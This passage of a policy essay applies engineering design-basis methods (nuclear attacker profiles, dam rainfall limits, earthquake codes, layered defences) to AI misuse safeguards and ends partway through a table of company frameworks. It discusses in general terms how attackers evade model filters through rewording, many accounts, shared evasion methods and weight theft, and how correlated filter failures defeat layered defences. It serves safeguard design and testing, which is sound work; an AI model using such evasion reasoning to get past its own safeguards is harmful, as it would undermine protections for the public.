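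Under the chemical rule, an operator gets credit for a wall only if the wall would survive the accident. A similar test would be useful for AI safeguards. Filters and account monitoring could count in a scenario that begins with an ordinary user opening an account, but the developer should get no credit for them in one that begins with the theft of the model's weights, because they do not protect a stolen copy.

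Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, consider how far such methods would work for AI. Both specialise in the safety of critical systems such as aircraft controls. They start from the problem that the developer of a general-purpose model does not know where or how people will use it, so there are infinitely many possible situations. In other fields, engineers handle this by choosing justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, that cover the less severe ones. These are called design basis events, and the security equivalent is the design basis threat.

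The method works best when the events differ mainly in size. A sea wall that stops a ten-metre wave will also stop a five-metre one, but a filter that stops a skilled chemist may not stop a less skilled person who asks in an unusual way. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI events can vary in many respects, and that it may be hard to list enough of them to cover the possibilities. They also see difficulties in judging which events are credible.

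They want developers to study representative cases as well as worst cases, because minor harms can become intolerable when a widely used system repeats them on a huge scale. They complain that the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul focus on catastrophic misuse, with no explanation of how those dangers were selected. A developer could answer that a worst-case scenario is meant for one kind of harm and that ordinary fraud needs its own requirement. That answer seems reasonable if the developer also writes a requirement for fraud.

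They attribute no modern aircraft accidents to a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. In their account, the requirements had missed a hazard or dealt with it badly. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. If AI follows the same pattern, a scenario-based requirement is most likely to fail because the developer chose the wrong scenario, and the developer could pass every test in that scenario and still suffer a catastrophe.

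Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that red-teaming such opaque models can provide much confidence. They prefer to add a separate, simpler system, called a guard, to check what the main system does. They compare relying on adjustments to the model itself to having a fox guard a henhouse. In a design scenario, this would be a reason to give more credit to an independent filter than to refusal training. The filter's credit would still have to depend on evidence that it works, since many filters are AI models with similar weaknesses.

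### What does not carry over

Reactor designers and chemical operators can base the upper limit of their scenarios on their own equipment, since no pipe break can be larger than a complete rupture of the largest pipe. An attacker's skill, money and patience have no such limit, so the AI developer has to choose one.

The Yucca Mountain regulators could also assume that drilling methods would never change, since any other assumption about the distant future would have been a guess. An AI developer who assumed the same about attackers' methods might be wrong within months, so the chemical rule is a better model. It requires operators to review their analysis at least every five years, and to revise it within six months if a change at the plant could double or halve the danger distance. A developer could likewise review its analysis after events such as the discovery of a new way to evade its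 filters.

The driller differs from an attacker mainly in intent. He is looking for water, does not know the waste is there and gains nothing by reaching it. If the Department builds a stronger package, he does not look for a weaker one. The EPA rejected requests to include deliberate drilling, so its scenario offers little guidance on people who deliberately try to breach a barrier.

An attacker whose request is refused can reword it, open another account or switch to a different model. Testing safeguards with a single harmful request would be the AI equivalent of the single-borehole scenario, and safeguards that passed might fail against someone prepared to try fifty versions. A design scenario for misuse therefore has to include the attacker's knowledge and resources, and what they will do after the first refusal.

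## Designing against a specified attacker

Since the 1970s, nuclear regulators have used a design basis threat, which is a profile of the attackers a security system must defeat. It covers what the attackers know, what they carry and how they might behave. The operator of a nuclear plant must have defences that would stop these attackers, however unlikely an attack is.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first wrote such a profile because it knew of no credible threat to design against, according to Burnett (1988), who worked there. *Why a Design Basis Threat?* explains that the agency had already decided that nuclear plants needed protection from sabotage and theft. It studied past attacks and consulted experts on terrorism, crime and security, then devised a hypothetical attacker with attributes that would lead plants to build the level of protection it wanted. A regulator with little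 evidence about AI misuse could do the same, but it would first have to decide how much protection it wanted.

### What the American rule specifies

The rule, 10 CFR 73.1, contains one profile for sabotage and another for theft of nuclear material. Power reactors must defend against the first. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the most recent major revision, describes saboteurs who:

- have military skills, know which equipment to attack and are willing to kill or be killed;
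- can attack as one group, as several groups or as individuals, through one entrance or many;
- carry automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents;
- have help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may join in the violence;
- can arrive by land or water, and can combine an assault with a vehicle bomb;
- can also attack the plant's computers.

Plants must defend against these attackers with "high assurance", a term the NRC does not quantify. The acceptance criterion is that plants stop the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. Plants do not have to defeat the attackers outright, because that might require offensive tactics that private guards cannot legally use.

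The public rule leaves out the number of attackers, the exact weapons and the size of the bomb. The NRC puts those in restricted guidance, which it can update without changing the rule. Some members of the public called this secret rulemaking. The NRC replied that the guidance is not legally binding and that people could suggest how many attackers to assume without seeing the guidance. But they could not know whether the NRC's number was higher or lower than theirs. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, because if it published the exact number of attempts that safeguards must resist, attackers would know how many to make.

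### How the regulator chooses the attacker

NRC staff follow intelligence reports on terrorism worldwide and normally report to the agency's commissioners twice a year. They added a vehicle bomb to the profile after the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they began a broader revision, which the commissioners approved in April 2003.

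*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how NRC staff screened weapons and tactics for the profile. Staff first set aside any that were already in the profile, or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each of the others, they considered who had used it, how often, how easy it was to obtain and how well guarded the target had been. They also considered where it had been used, because terrorists in the United States would find it harder to organise and stay hidden than terrorists in a country at civil war. *Development and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat for Civilian Nuclear Facilities* (Yip and Whitney, 2020) reports that the NRC has since revised this process to reflect what it learned from the 2003 and 2007 reviews.

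To decide how many attackers to assume, NRC staff analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks and chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number, but thought a bigger group was more likely to be caught before attacking. So although a plant's operator does not need to know the probability of an attack, the NRC used judgments about likelihood to decide what kind of attack the plant must withstand.

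Even when an attack is well documented, its size can depend on how it is counted. Several commenters wanted the profile to include at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC pointed out that one government report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had treated them as a single act by four teams. If the hijackings are counted separately, the largest group had about five members. AI developers will have a similar problem if 50 people use the same published method to evade a filter, because the developers could count those people as 50 weak attackers or one strong one.

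In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to plant owners, state governments and other federal agencies, and the industry's trade association objected to several parts of it.

| Part of the profile | Industry's objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb this large was improbable, and some sites lacked the land to keep it at a safe distance | Staff reduced it to the size the industry had proposed |
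| Weapons | Defending against one of them would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, and up to $2 million a year after that | Staff removed several, and the commissioners removed two more |
| Violent insider | Equipment would cost $2 million to $8 million per site, and extra staff $5 million a year | The insider stayed, but plants could treat one as less likely if they screened employees closely |

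The staff had good evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

GAO called the process generally logical but said it created the appearance that the industry had influenced the assessment of the threat. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, saying GAO had documented "inappropriate influence". NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. It is hard to tell who was right, because the same staff analysed the intelligence and received the industry's objections at the same time. The NRC said it would do the intelligence analysis first in future.

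The Department of Energy, which has its own facilities that saboteurs might attack, used intelligence similar to the NRC's to set the number of attackers in its profile. But it included several weapons that the NRC did not. The two agencies therefore required different levels of defence against the same kind of attack despite having much the same evidence, which suggests that these requirements depend heavily on judgment.

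An AI developer that writes its own attacker profile separates threat analysis from cost even less than the NRC did in 2003, because the same company decides which attackers are realistic and pays for the safeguards against them. It could reduce this conflict of interest by having outside specialists draft the profile before its product teams estimate the cost of the safeguards.

### Testing the defences with mock attacks

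The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team stages a mock assault using the weapons and tactics in the profile. The attackers try to reach a "target set", a group of components whose destruction would release radioactive material. Both sides fire blanks and lasers, and wear sensors that record hits. The NRC inspects each plant this way at least every three years, typically with three mock attacks over three days.

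GAO watched an inspection at a plant whose defences looked impressive. In all three mock attacks, some or all of the attackers got through the perimeter. In two, they reached their targets, though it was unclear whether the guards should have been credited with stopping them first. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant then passed a second inspection.

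A design scenario can lead defenders to prepare for the test instead of a real attack. In two of the test attacks at that plant, guards left positions covering a hole in the perimeter once they had accounted for as many attackers as the profile allows, though a real group might have had one more member. AI developers can make the same mistake if they know which harmful requests red-teamers will use, because they can build a filter that blocks those requests and little else.

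According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the NRC carried out 23 inspections in 2012. Eleven found deficiencies, nearly all of them minor, and in one exercise the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set. These figures are only a rough guide to how a plant would perform in a real attack, because the guards know to within a few hours when the mock attack will come. GAO also saw a lapse in secrecy that might have revealed an attack plan to the guards in advance.

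Mock attacks are also too infrequent to measure reliability. At three every three years, a plant would need three centuries to record the 300 consecutive failed attacks that would support a claim that attackers succeed at most one time in 100. The exercises are more useful for finding weaknesses that the owner can fix. Red-teaming an AI system is much cheaper, so a developer can run enough attempts to measure a success rate, at least for the kinds of attack its testers think of.

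The testers' independence has also been controversial. Wackenhut, the company that managed the mock attackers, also guarded many of the plants. The NRC acknowledged that this might look like a conflict of interest, but said that it designed and judged the exercises itself and that nobody could take part in an attack on their own plant. An AI developer that employs its own red-teamers could similarly let an outside body design the test and judge whether the safeguards passed.

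### Where the operator's duty stops

The longest-running dispute is about how capable the attacker in the profile should be. Some argue that nuclear plants should be able to defeat the most dangerous attacker known to be plausible, because a release of radiation harms the public equally whoever causes it. Others argue that a company should have to defeat only the attackers private guards can reasonably be expected to stop, and that the government should deal with the rest.

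The NRC takes the second view. Its 2003 order described the profile as the largest threat that a private guard force should reasonably be expected to face under existing law. In 2007 the NRC added that the profile was never meant to be a worst case, since there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. The NRC also considers it unreasonable to require private guards to defeat an attacker who could be stopped only with powerful weapons that they can't legally own.

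A 1967 rule also limits the operator's duty by exempting plants from having to defend against an "enemy of the United States". Regulators wrote it amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. When commenters asked whether al-Qaeda counted as such an enemy, the NRC answered that the profile is based on what attackers can do, regardless of who they are or who sponsors them. A plant must therefore defend against a terrorist group with the capabilities in the profile, but not against one with greater capabilities, even if no state supports it.

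Air attack was the most contested case. The NRC received 919 comments on its proposed rule, and about 820 of them favoured shielding reactors from aircraft with steel beams and cables or a similar barrier. The NRC refused to add air attack to the profile, which would have made plant owners responsible for stopping one, because stopping a hostile aircraft could require missiles, which are a matter for the military. It relied instead on better airport security and on measures it had already ordered plants to take to limit the damage from large fires and explosions. In 2009 it also required designers of new reactors to show that if a large airliner hit, either the core would stay cool or the containment would remain intact.

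Critics replied that if private guards could not defeat an attacker, the government would have to take over security. The NRC said it had no power to deploy troops. It also opposed a federal guard force, which it estimated would need more than 7,000 new employees and might cost over $1 billion a year. Some commenters asked for at least a clear boundary between the company's duties and the government's. The NRC thought a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and preferred that everyone plan their response together.

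This is the weakest part of the NRC's position. Limiting the operator's duty is defensible if someone else can deal with the stronger attackers, but the NRC could not guarantee that anyone would. Joint planning helps, but if police or soldiers arrive too late, nobody has clearly failed in their duty.

Cost could also influence what counts as "reasonable". The NRC said that costs had not determined the profile, and agreed that the law forbids it to consider them when deciding how much protection is adequate. Yet its staff had asked the industry for cost estimates in 2003, and one commissioner told GAO that he supported including a particular weapon in the profile partly because he thought defending against it was affordable. GAO recommended explicit criteria for what private guards could reasonably be asked to do. The NRC said in its 2007 rule that detailed criteria would be "unduly restrictive",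 but GAO cited that rule when it recorded its recommendation as implemented.

The dispute continued after 2007. According to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, NRC staff proposed adding more capabilities to the secret part of the profile in January 2009, and the commissioners rejected the proposal in a 2–2 vote. Critics still complained that the profile left out weapons that terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades.

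An AI company can also reasonably say that it should not have to defeat a foreign intelligence service on its own. But asking what private guards can reasonably do assumes that the plant will keep running. A developer that cannot protect a dangerous model from a plausible attacker, and cannot name anyone else who will, can still choose not to release it. If the worry is theft, the developer may have to avoid training the model at all, since thieves can steal an unreleased model.

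### Attacker classes for model weights

The closest AI counterpart to the design basis threat is a set of security levels for model weights. Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They divided attackers into five classes, according to their skill, numbers, time, money and existing access:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy opportunities;
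3. criminal syndicates and malicious insiders;
4. routine operations by leading state hacking organisations;
5. top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Each class of attack has a matching security level, which a developer reaches when its defences would probably stop most attacks in that class. Like the NRC, Nevo and colleagues start from what the attacker can do. Company frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice also set security goals by naming the kinds of attacker to keep out.

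The NRC gives all comparable plants the same attacker profile, while the RAND scheme has several levels, and someone has to choose one. The Department of Energy makes a similar choice when it requires stronger defences at sites that store nuclear weapons than at sites where the worst outcome is a release of radiation. By that reasoning, a developer should choose the security level according to the harm a thief could do with the model. A model no more dangerous than those anyone can download might need only the second level, while one that could help a state build a new kind of weapon might need the fifth.

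Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. This again raises the question of who deals with the strongest attackers. A state might secretly recruit employees or tamper with hardware before delivery, and a private company has limited means of detecting either.

### When the attacker is a customer

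An attacker who misuses a model through a public service can open an account like anyone else, without having to break in. This changes several of the attributes that matter in an attacker profile.

| | Sabotage of a nuclear plant | Theft of model weights | Misuse through a public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Must break in, perhaps with an insider's help | Must break in, perhaps with an insider's help | Has an ordinary account |
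| Number of attempts | Usually one | Several, if nobody notices | Possibly thousands |
| Cost of failure to the attacker | Death or arrest | Exposure and lost access | A refusal or a closed account |
| Result of success | Damage to the plant | A permanent copy without the developer's filters | An answer, which may be one step of many |

The number of attempts matters most. If each attempt has a probability p of getting past the safeguards, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

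1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than these figures suggest, and one who keeps running into the same effective filter will do worse. But a developer still can't say whether its safeguards are strong enough without specifying how many attempts they must withstand.

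Account bans limit the number of attempts by forcing an attacker to obtain new accounts. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests on average, an attacker who wants to make 1,000 needs about 50 accounts. A profile should therefore specify how many accounts the attacker can obtain, which depends on their money and on how carefully the developer checks identities. It should also specify what kind of access they have, because someone who has tricked their way into a programme for vetted biologists may face weaker filters than an ordinary customer, just as an insider at a nuclear plant has already passed some of the barriers.

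Attackers can also share what they learn. A method of evading a model's filters may work for every customer until the developer fixes it, whereas a gap in one plant's fence helps a saboteur only at that plant. One skilled person can therefore make thousands of unskilled people more dangerous. A profile of a novice should assume that the novice can use every evasion method in public circulation at the time of the test, including those a novice could not have discovered. The NRC made a comparable assumption when it decided that saboteurs would already know which equipment to attack.

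The profile needs separate entries for skill at evading safeguards and knowledge of the dangerous subject. An expert hacker may not recognise a useful answer about biology, while an experienced biologist may need only one missing detail and know how to ask for it. If the profile combined the two into a single "sophistication" rating, the developer might never test its safeguards against the biologist, who needs the fewest successful requests.

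The profile also has to specify how attackers work together. The NRC's proposed rule described attackers able to operate as "one or more teams", and commenters complained that a plant could satisfy this by preparing for a single team. The final version requires plants to defend against each mode of attack, so a plan fails if it would stop only one large group or only several small ones. An AI requirement that mentioned "an individual or a group" would have the same flaw. The requirement should be that safeguards withstand both a patient individual and a group that divides the work among its members, because account monitoring that detects the first may miss the second.

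The developer has one advantage over the guards at a nuclear plant because attackers have to use its system to get what they want. It can record their requests and may be able to intervene before they have everything they need. If it detects a new method of evasion after the first few successes, it can block that method for everyone. A profile should therefore include how much time the attacker needs between the first suspicious request and the last useful answer, since the developer has to detect and stop the attack within that time.

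## How severe the design case should be, and what to require beyond it

Whoever writes an attacker profile must decide how much skill, money and time to assume the attacker has. The "worst case" that many people would want safeguards to withstand can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | For a dam | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst on record | The largest flood known on the river | The most effective misuse seen so far |
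| Worst credible | The largest flood that specialists consider realistic | The most capable attacker that specialists consider realistic |
| Worst physically possible | The flood from the most rain the atmosphere could produce | The most harm that any attacker could do with the model |
| Worst imaginable | Any flood someone can describe | Any attack someone can describe |

The worst imaginable case cannot set a requirement because someone can always describe a worse one. Maximin has the same problem. The worst case on record is easier to agree on but soon goes out of date. According to the National Weather Service, engineers designed early spillways (the channels that carry floodwater past a dam) mainly from the largest known floods on the same stream. The agency's *Technical Paper No. 38* (1960) included the heaviest rainfalls observed in the western United States, and storms exceeded some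 of them within about six years.

AI developers have no catastrophic attack on record to design for, and most of what they know about lesser misuse comes from weaker models. They therefore have to choose between designing for the worst physically possible case and designing for the worst credible one. Dam engineers tried for more than 80 years to design for the worst physically possible case.

### Probable maximum precipitation

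Probable maximum precipitation is the rainfall that American engineers use to design dams whose failure would probably kill people. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) counts more than 16,000 such dams. The method began after a flood in March 1913 killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. Engineers planning flood defences for Ohio's Miami River collected records of extreme storms from around the country and worked out how much rain each would have dropped on the Miami's basin.

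In the 1940s the US Weather Bureau added a second step, which allows for the possibility that the same storm could have occurred in wetter air:

estimated rainfall = observed rainfall × (greatest moisture at the site ÷ moisture during the storm)

If a storm dropped 400 mm of rain from air holding 50 mm of water, and the air at the dam could hold 65 mm, the estimate would be 400 × 65/50 = 520 mm. (These figures are invented.)

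The Bureau presented the result as an upper bound. In 1939 it said it aimed to find the storm that could not be exceeded "under any combination of meteorological factors". Robert Horton, a leading hydrologist, thought a small stream could not produce a great Mississippi flood, just as a hen could not lay an egg a yard across. By 1956 the Bureau had replaced the term "maximum possible" with "probable maximum" because its data and understanding were limited, but it said it did not intend to change the values.

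Estimates for the eastern United States still rose by 10 to 30 per cent between 1947 and 1978. More recent studies for several eastern states produced figures 20 to 60 per cent below the federal ones. The National Academies attribute this largely to stricter judgments about where certain storms could have occurred, especially the 1942 storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, whose record rainfall was measured with a mason jar. A true physical limit would not fall because meteorologists revised their judgments about where storms could occur.

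Some storms also exceeded the estimates. The trade publication NS Energy reported that in many parts of Britain, new estimates of the rain expected once in 10,000 years were higher than the official "maximum", so at least one set of figures had to be wrong.

The 2024 committee found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound. It recommended redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period, which means someone has to choose the probability. Rough assessments put the annual chance of exceeding the existing estimates anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million, so engineers had been using the same term for levels of protection that differed by a factor of 1,000. The committee calculated that if every high-hazard dam could withstand only the one-in-10,000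 rainfall, about two a year would fail catastrophically, which it thought society would not accept. At one in 10 million, the same arithmetic gives one failure in about 600 years.

These probabilities are hard to estimate because rainfall records go back only decades to about a century. For Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the National Academies give a range spanning a factor of nearly 1,000 for the yearly chance that rain will exceed the "maximum". Their committee hopes that detailed climate simulations will provide better estimates within a decade. Kinder and Margo (2025), in *Probable Maximums Should Probably Have Rare Probabilities*, a paper for dam safety officials, expect that it will be hard to extrapolate credibly to such rare storms. The new definition is more honest than the old one, but it requires a probability that nobody can yet estimate well.

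In practice, the Bureau had always estimated the worst credible storm rather than the worst physically possible one. Its meteorologists wrote in 1966 that moving storms without restriction and combining the highest values of wind, moisture and every other factor would give unrealistic results. They used judgment to decide which values to maximize and which to set lower.

An AI developer that claimed to defend against "the most capable attacker possible" would be making the same mistake with less justification, because physics governs rainfall but sets no limit on an attacker's skill. The developer can say only that it chose the most capable attacker it considered credible, and explain why. It can also state the date of the models and evasion methods that the profile assumes, which would serve the same purpose as the committee's phrase about a climate period.

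### The maximum considered earthquake

American earthquake engineers started with a probability and later added a scenario. Until 1997, building codes used the level of shaking that had a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which happens about once in 500 years. The Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) explains that engineers became more worried about rare earthquakes after one in Armenia in 1988 killed an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 people. In parts of the central and eastern United States, strong earthquakes are so infrequent that 500-year shaking did not represent them well. A new code committee therefore chose shaking with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 2,500 years, and called it the maximum considered earthquake.

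Near the most active faults in California, the same probability gave very high values. Suppose a fault produces a large earthquake every 250 years. Over 2,500 years it produces ten, so shaking that occurs only once in that time is roughly the strongest of the ten:

percentile = 1 − 250/2,500 = 0.9

Instruments 10 km from the fault have recorded peak accelerations from 0.15 to 1.0 times gravity in earthquakes of about magnitude 7, so the 90th percentile can be far above the median. Engineers in the West thought it unreasonable and too expensive to design for such strong shaking. Committee members also suspected that the highest values came from crude prediction models, not from a real danger.

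They capped the probabilistic value with a scenario: a large earthquake on a known active fault nearby, with shaking at the 84th percentile. The rule survives in the 2022 edition of ASCE 7, the national standard for the loads that buildings must withstand. In simplified notation, the formula in USGS's *Gridded risk-targeted spectral response acceleration data* is

design value = min(R, max(S, F))

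R is the value derived from a target risk of collapse, S is the value from the scenario, and F is a fixed floor. If R is 2.4 times gravity, S is 1.9 and F is 1.5, engineers use 1.9. If R is instead 0.8, they use 0.8, and the scenario has no effect. The floor stops a mild scenario from reducing the requirement too far.

Since 2009, the target has been a 1 per cent risk of collapse in 50 years for an ordinary building. Where the cap applies, the calculated risk was as high as 9.45 per cent under the 2014 maps. Some engineers wanted to set an explicit, higher risk target for sites near active faults. The Council's committee was unwilling and preferred to leave the risk there "an essentially uncontrolled outcome" of the choice of earthquake, although people who live near the faults bear that risk with or without a stated target. The true risk may be lower than 9.45 per cent if the prediction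 models do exaggerate the strongest shaking.

*Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (Stewart, Luco and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to phase out the cap. One would slightly raise the tolerable risk of collapse across the country, and the other would raise it only near California's most active faults. The 2020 provisions adopted neither. The committee had worried that accepting more risk everywhere would leave some eastern cities poorly protected. If design shaking were set at about the 1,200-year level, shaking from the main earthquake threatening Charleston or New York would have roughly an even chance of exceeding it for short, stiff buildings.

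The scenario also became harder to define. In 2014 scientists published a model of California's faults in which several could rupture together, so they no longer assigned each fault a characteristic earthquake of limited size. Without an agreed magnitude, the government's seismologists could not calculate the cap. The committee decided to select the scenario earthquakes from the probabilistic analysis, so the cap now depends partly on the calculation it was meant to limit.

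An AI regulator could use a similar cap. If a risk calculation implies safeguards too strong for anyone to verify, the regulator could instead require safeguards that withstand the strongest credible attacker, and set a minimum that every dangerous model must meet. It should then publish its best estimate of the remaining risk, however rough. Some members of the earthquake committee thought a named scenario would also help them explain the level of protection to people without technical training, and describing a particular attacker could do the same for AI safeguards.

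### Which attacks are credible

A credibility cut-off is a rule for leaving scenarios out of the design basis. It can be a probability below which engineers ignore an event, or a physical reason why the event could not happen. The Miami River engineers relied on a physical reason when they left out a 1916 North Carolina storm that had dropped far more rain than any other in their collection. They argued that such storms could not cross the mountains. The 2024 committee considered this argument reasonable but subjective, though other meteorologists could at least check it.

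A company can get around a probability cut-off by dividing one attack into several. Suppose a regulator ignores any attack with a yearly probability below one in a million, and a company faces one with a probability of one in 200,000. The company divides it into ten equally likely versions that differ only in how the attacker words the requests. Each version has a probability of one in two million, so the regulator ignores all ten, even though the total danger is the same. The cut-off should therefore apply to the combined probability of all attacks that would exploit the same weakness.

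Nobody can estimate such small probabilities for biological misuse, so a developer should exclude an attacker only if it can say what that person would need and why they could not get it. The developer controls some of these limits. If the system allows only a thousand requests a day per account, an attacker with one account cannot make a million, although the developer must still consider someone with many accounts.

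The Bureau's caution about combining extremes applies less well to attackers than to storms. A wealthy attacker can hire a biologist and a hacker, whereas strong winds don't make the air moister, so a profile that combines considerable money and skill may be quite realistic. A profile that gives one person a state's budget, an insider's access and unlimited patience probably isn't realistic, unless the developer means to defend against states.

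### Margins

A margin is extra strength beyond the design scenario to cover error and ignorance. Meteorologists add one to their rainfall estimates by drawing a smooth curve above the largest adjusted storms, because more extreme conditions may have gone unrecorded. The 2024 committee thought the adjustment for wetter air also worked as a plausible safety factor, though it had no solid scientific basis.

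Engineers sometimes rely on a margin to meet the requirement itself. The 1997 earthquake provisions set the design shaking at two-thirds of the maximum considered earthquake because typical buildings were believed to withstand about 1.5 times the design shaking with little risk of collapse. The margin therefore brings the building up to the maximum considered earthquake (2/3 × 1.5 = 1), with nothing left over for stronger shaking. Even at that level, later studies put the chance of collapse for a typical well-designed building at up to about 10 per cent. An AI developer that relies on its filters being stronger than the tests suggest should not count that extra strength again as protection against a stronger attacker.

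A margin for AI safeguards needs a unit, such as hours of effort, number of attempts or number of accounts. If the attacker in the scenario spends 200 hours trying to evade the safeguards, a margin of 1.5 would require the safeguards to withstand 300 hours of red-teaming. The margin should be based on experience where possible. If the public had found ways around a developer's earlier filters in a third of the time the developer's red-teamers needed, a margin of 3 would be easier to defend than 1.5.

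If the effects of three inputs multiply, adding a safety margin of 1.5 to each makes the combined requirement about 3.4 times as demanding, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should be. Requiring a filter to withstand more hours of attack also protects mainly against an attacker who is more persistent than expected. A new technique might defeat the filter in minutes, however long it withstood the old ones.

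### Failure just beyond the design case

A small increase in severity can make a working system fail completely, which engineers call a cliff edge. A dam, for example, may hold back a rising flood until water pours over the top, and then collapse. In June 1972, record rainfall at Rapid City, South Dakota, led to the failure of Canyon Lake Dam and 238 deaths. Nuclear regulators paid more attention to cliff edges after the Fukushima accident of 2011, in which a tsunami higher than the plant's defences disabled its emergency power.

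Engineers look for cliff edges by continuing the analysis beyond the design scenario. Suppose two AI systems both let through 1 per cent of harmful requests from an attacker who has spent 200 hours on evasion. After 250 hours, the first lets through 2 per cent, but the second lets through 90 per cent because the attacker has found a method that works on almost any request. A developer that stopped testing at 200 hours would think the two systems equally safe.

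At 250 hours, the developer can set a less demanding criterion than full effectiveness. Requiring full effectiveness there would only move the design scenario and leave the same question about 300 hours. The earthquake provisions also set a less demanding criterion for the more severe case. In the smaller design earthquake, buildings should avoid most life-threatening damage, including from falling ceilings and fittings, and hospitals should keep working. In the maximum considered earthquake, the aim is only to prevent collapse. The developer might similarly require safeguards to block useful answers within the design scenario. Beyond it, the requirement might be to detect the attacker and close the account before the attacker has enough answers to be dangerous.

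### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to defeat another. Suppose an AI system has two filters, and each stops 99 per cent of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

so together they stop 99.99 per cent. Now suppose that a share q of attempts uses a technique that defeats both filters. Each filter still stops 99 per cent overall, and its other failures are independent of the other filter's. The share that gets past both is then

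q + (0.01 − q)² ÷ (1 − q)

| Attempts using a technique that defeats both (q) | Successes per 10,000 attempts | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 99.89% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% |

In the last row, the second filter adds nothing. If an attacker publishes the technique and everyone starts using it, q approaches 100 per cent and neither filter stops much. The original 99 per cent figure applied only to the mix of techniques in the test.

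A developer can check for this problem without making the tens of thousands of attempts needed to confirm 99.99 per cent. Red-teamers first attack one filter with the other switched off. At a success rate of 1 per cent, they need about 2,000 attempts to get 20 successes. They then try those 20 on the second filter. If failures are independent, probably none will get through. If half of the first filter's failures come from a shared technique, as in the third row, about ten will.

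Layers are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. Two filters trained on similar data may both miss the same disguised request, whereas an identity check does not depend on how the request is worded. Extra layers also inconvenience legitimate users. If two filters each wrongly block 1 per cent of legitimate requests and their mistakes are independent, together they will block nearly 2 per cent.

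Many engineers of critical systems also apply a single-failure rule, under which no one failure may cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part. The American reactor rule likewise requires emergency cooling to work with one component out of action. A single-failure rule protects against mistakes in the reliability figures. A valve that supposedly fails once in a million uses may fail much more often if the manufacturer tested it under the wrong conditions.

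To apply the rule to AI, a developer has to decide what counts as one failure. Switching off each safeguard in turn and repeating the tests is a good start, but it can miss a single cause that disables several safeguards at once. In the last row of the table, one evasion technique accounts for every success against both filters, so the system breaks the rule despite having two layers. One mistaken setting might also turn off every filter for a group of customers, and one stolen staff password might give an attacker control of both the filters and the monitoring. The developer should therefore list possible causes of failure as well as safeguards.

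### Removing a safeguard whatever the cause

Structural engineers can prepare for events that nobody has identified. They remove one column or section of wall from the calculations and check whether the rest of the building would stand. The check is the same whether a gas explosion, a lorry or something else causes the loss. Some local damage is acceptable, but the loss of one column should not bring down the whole building.

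An AI developer could assume in the same way that refusal training has failed completely and the model tries to answer every request. It would then measure how many dangerous answers still got past the filters, and how long the monitoring took to close the accounts involved. It could repeat the exercise assuming that the filters, the monitoring and the vetting of users had each failed in turn. The results would remain useful if an attacker defeated one of these safeguards with a method that nobody had predicted.

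Theft of the model's weights is the hardest case. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and can probably train away its refusals. If the model is dangerous enough, security is therefore the only safeguard against a catastrophe. An engineer whose building would collapse without a particular column can make that column much stronger or change the design so that less depends on it. The developer can likewise strengthen its security or try to leave the most hazardous material out of the model's training, so that a stolen copy is less useful.

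Removing only one column is a convention, since a large bomb could destroy two. An attacker who defeats refusal training will then attack the filters, so this test supplements the design scenario.

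## What AI developers and laws require now

We can read the rules set by AI companies and legislatures as design bases, though neither uses that term. A complete rule would specify the attacker, the harm, how strong the safeguards must be, what result counts as success, and a margin. Most rules in force in late 2026 describe the harm in some detail and the attacker in outline, but are vague about how strong the safeguards must be.

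Most current frameworks combine the risk-based and scenario-based approaches. A capability threshold determines when safeguards are required, and the developer must then argue that the remaining risk is low, usually without giving a probability. Two examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

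| | Anthropic: known weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons | OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A novice with basic relevant training | Not specified |
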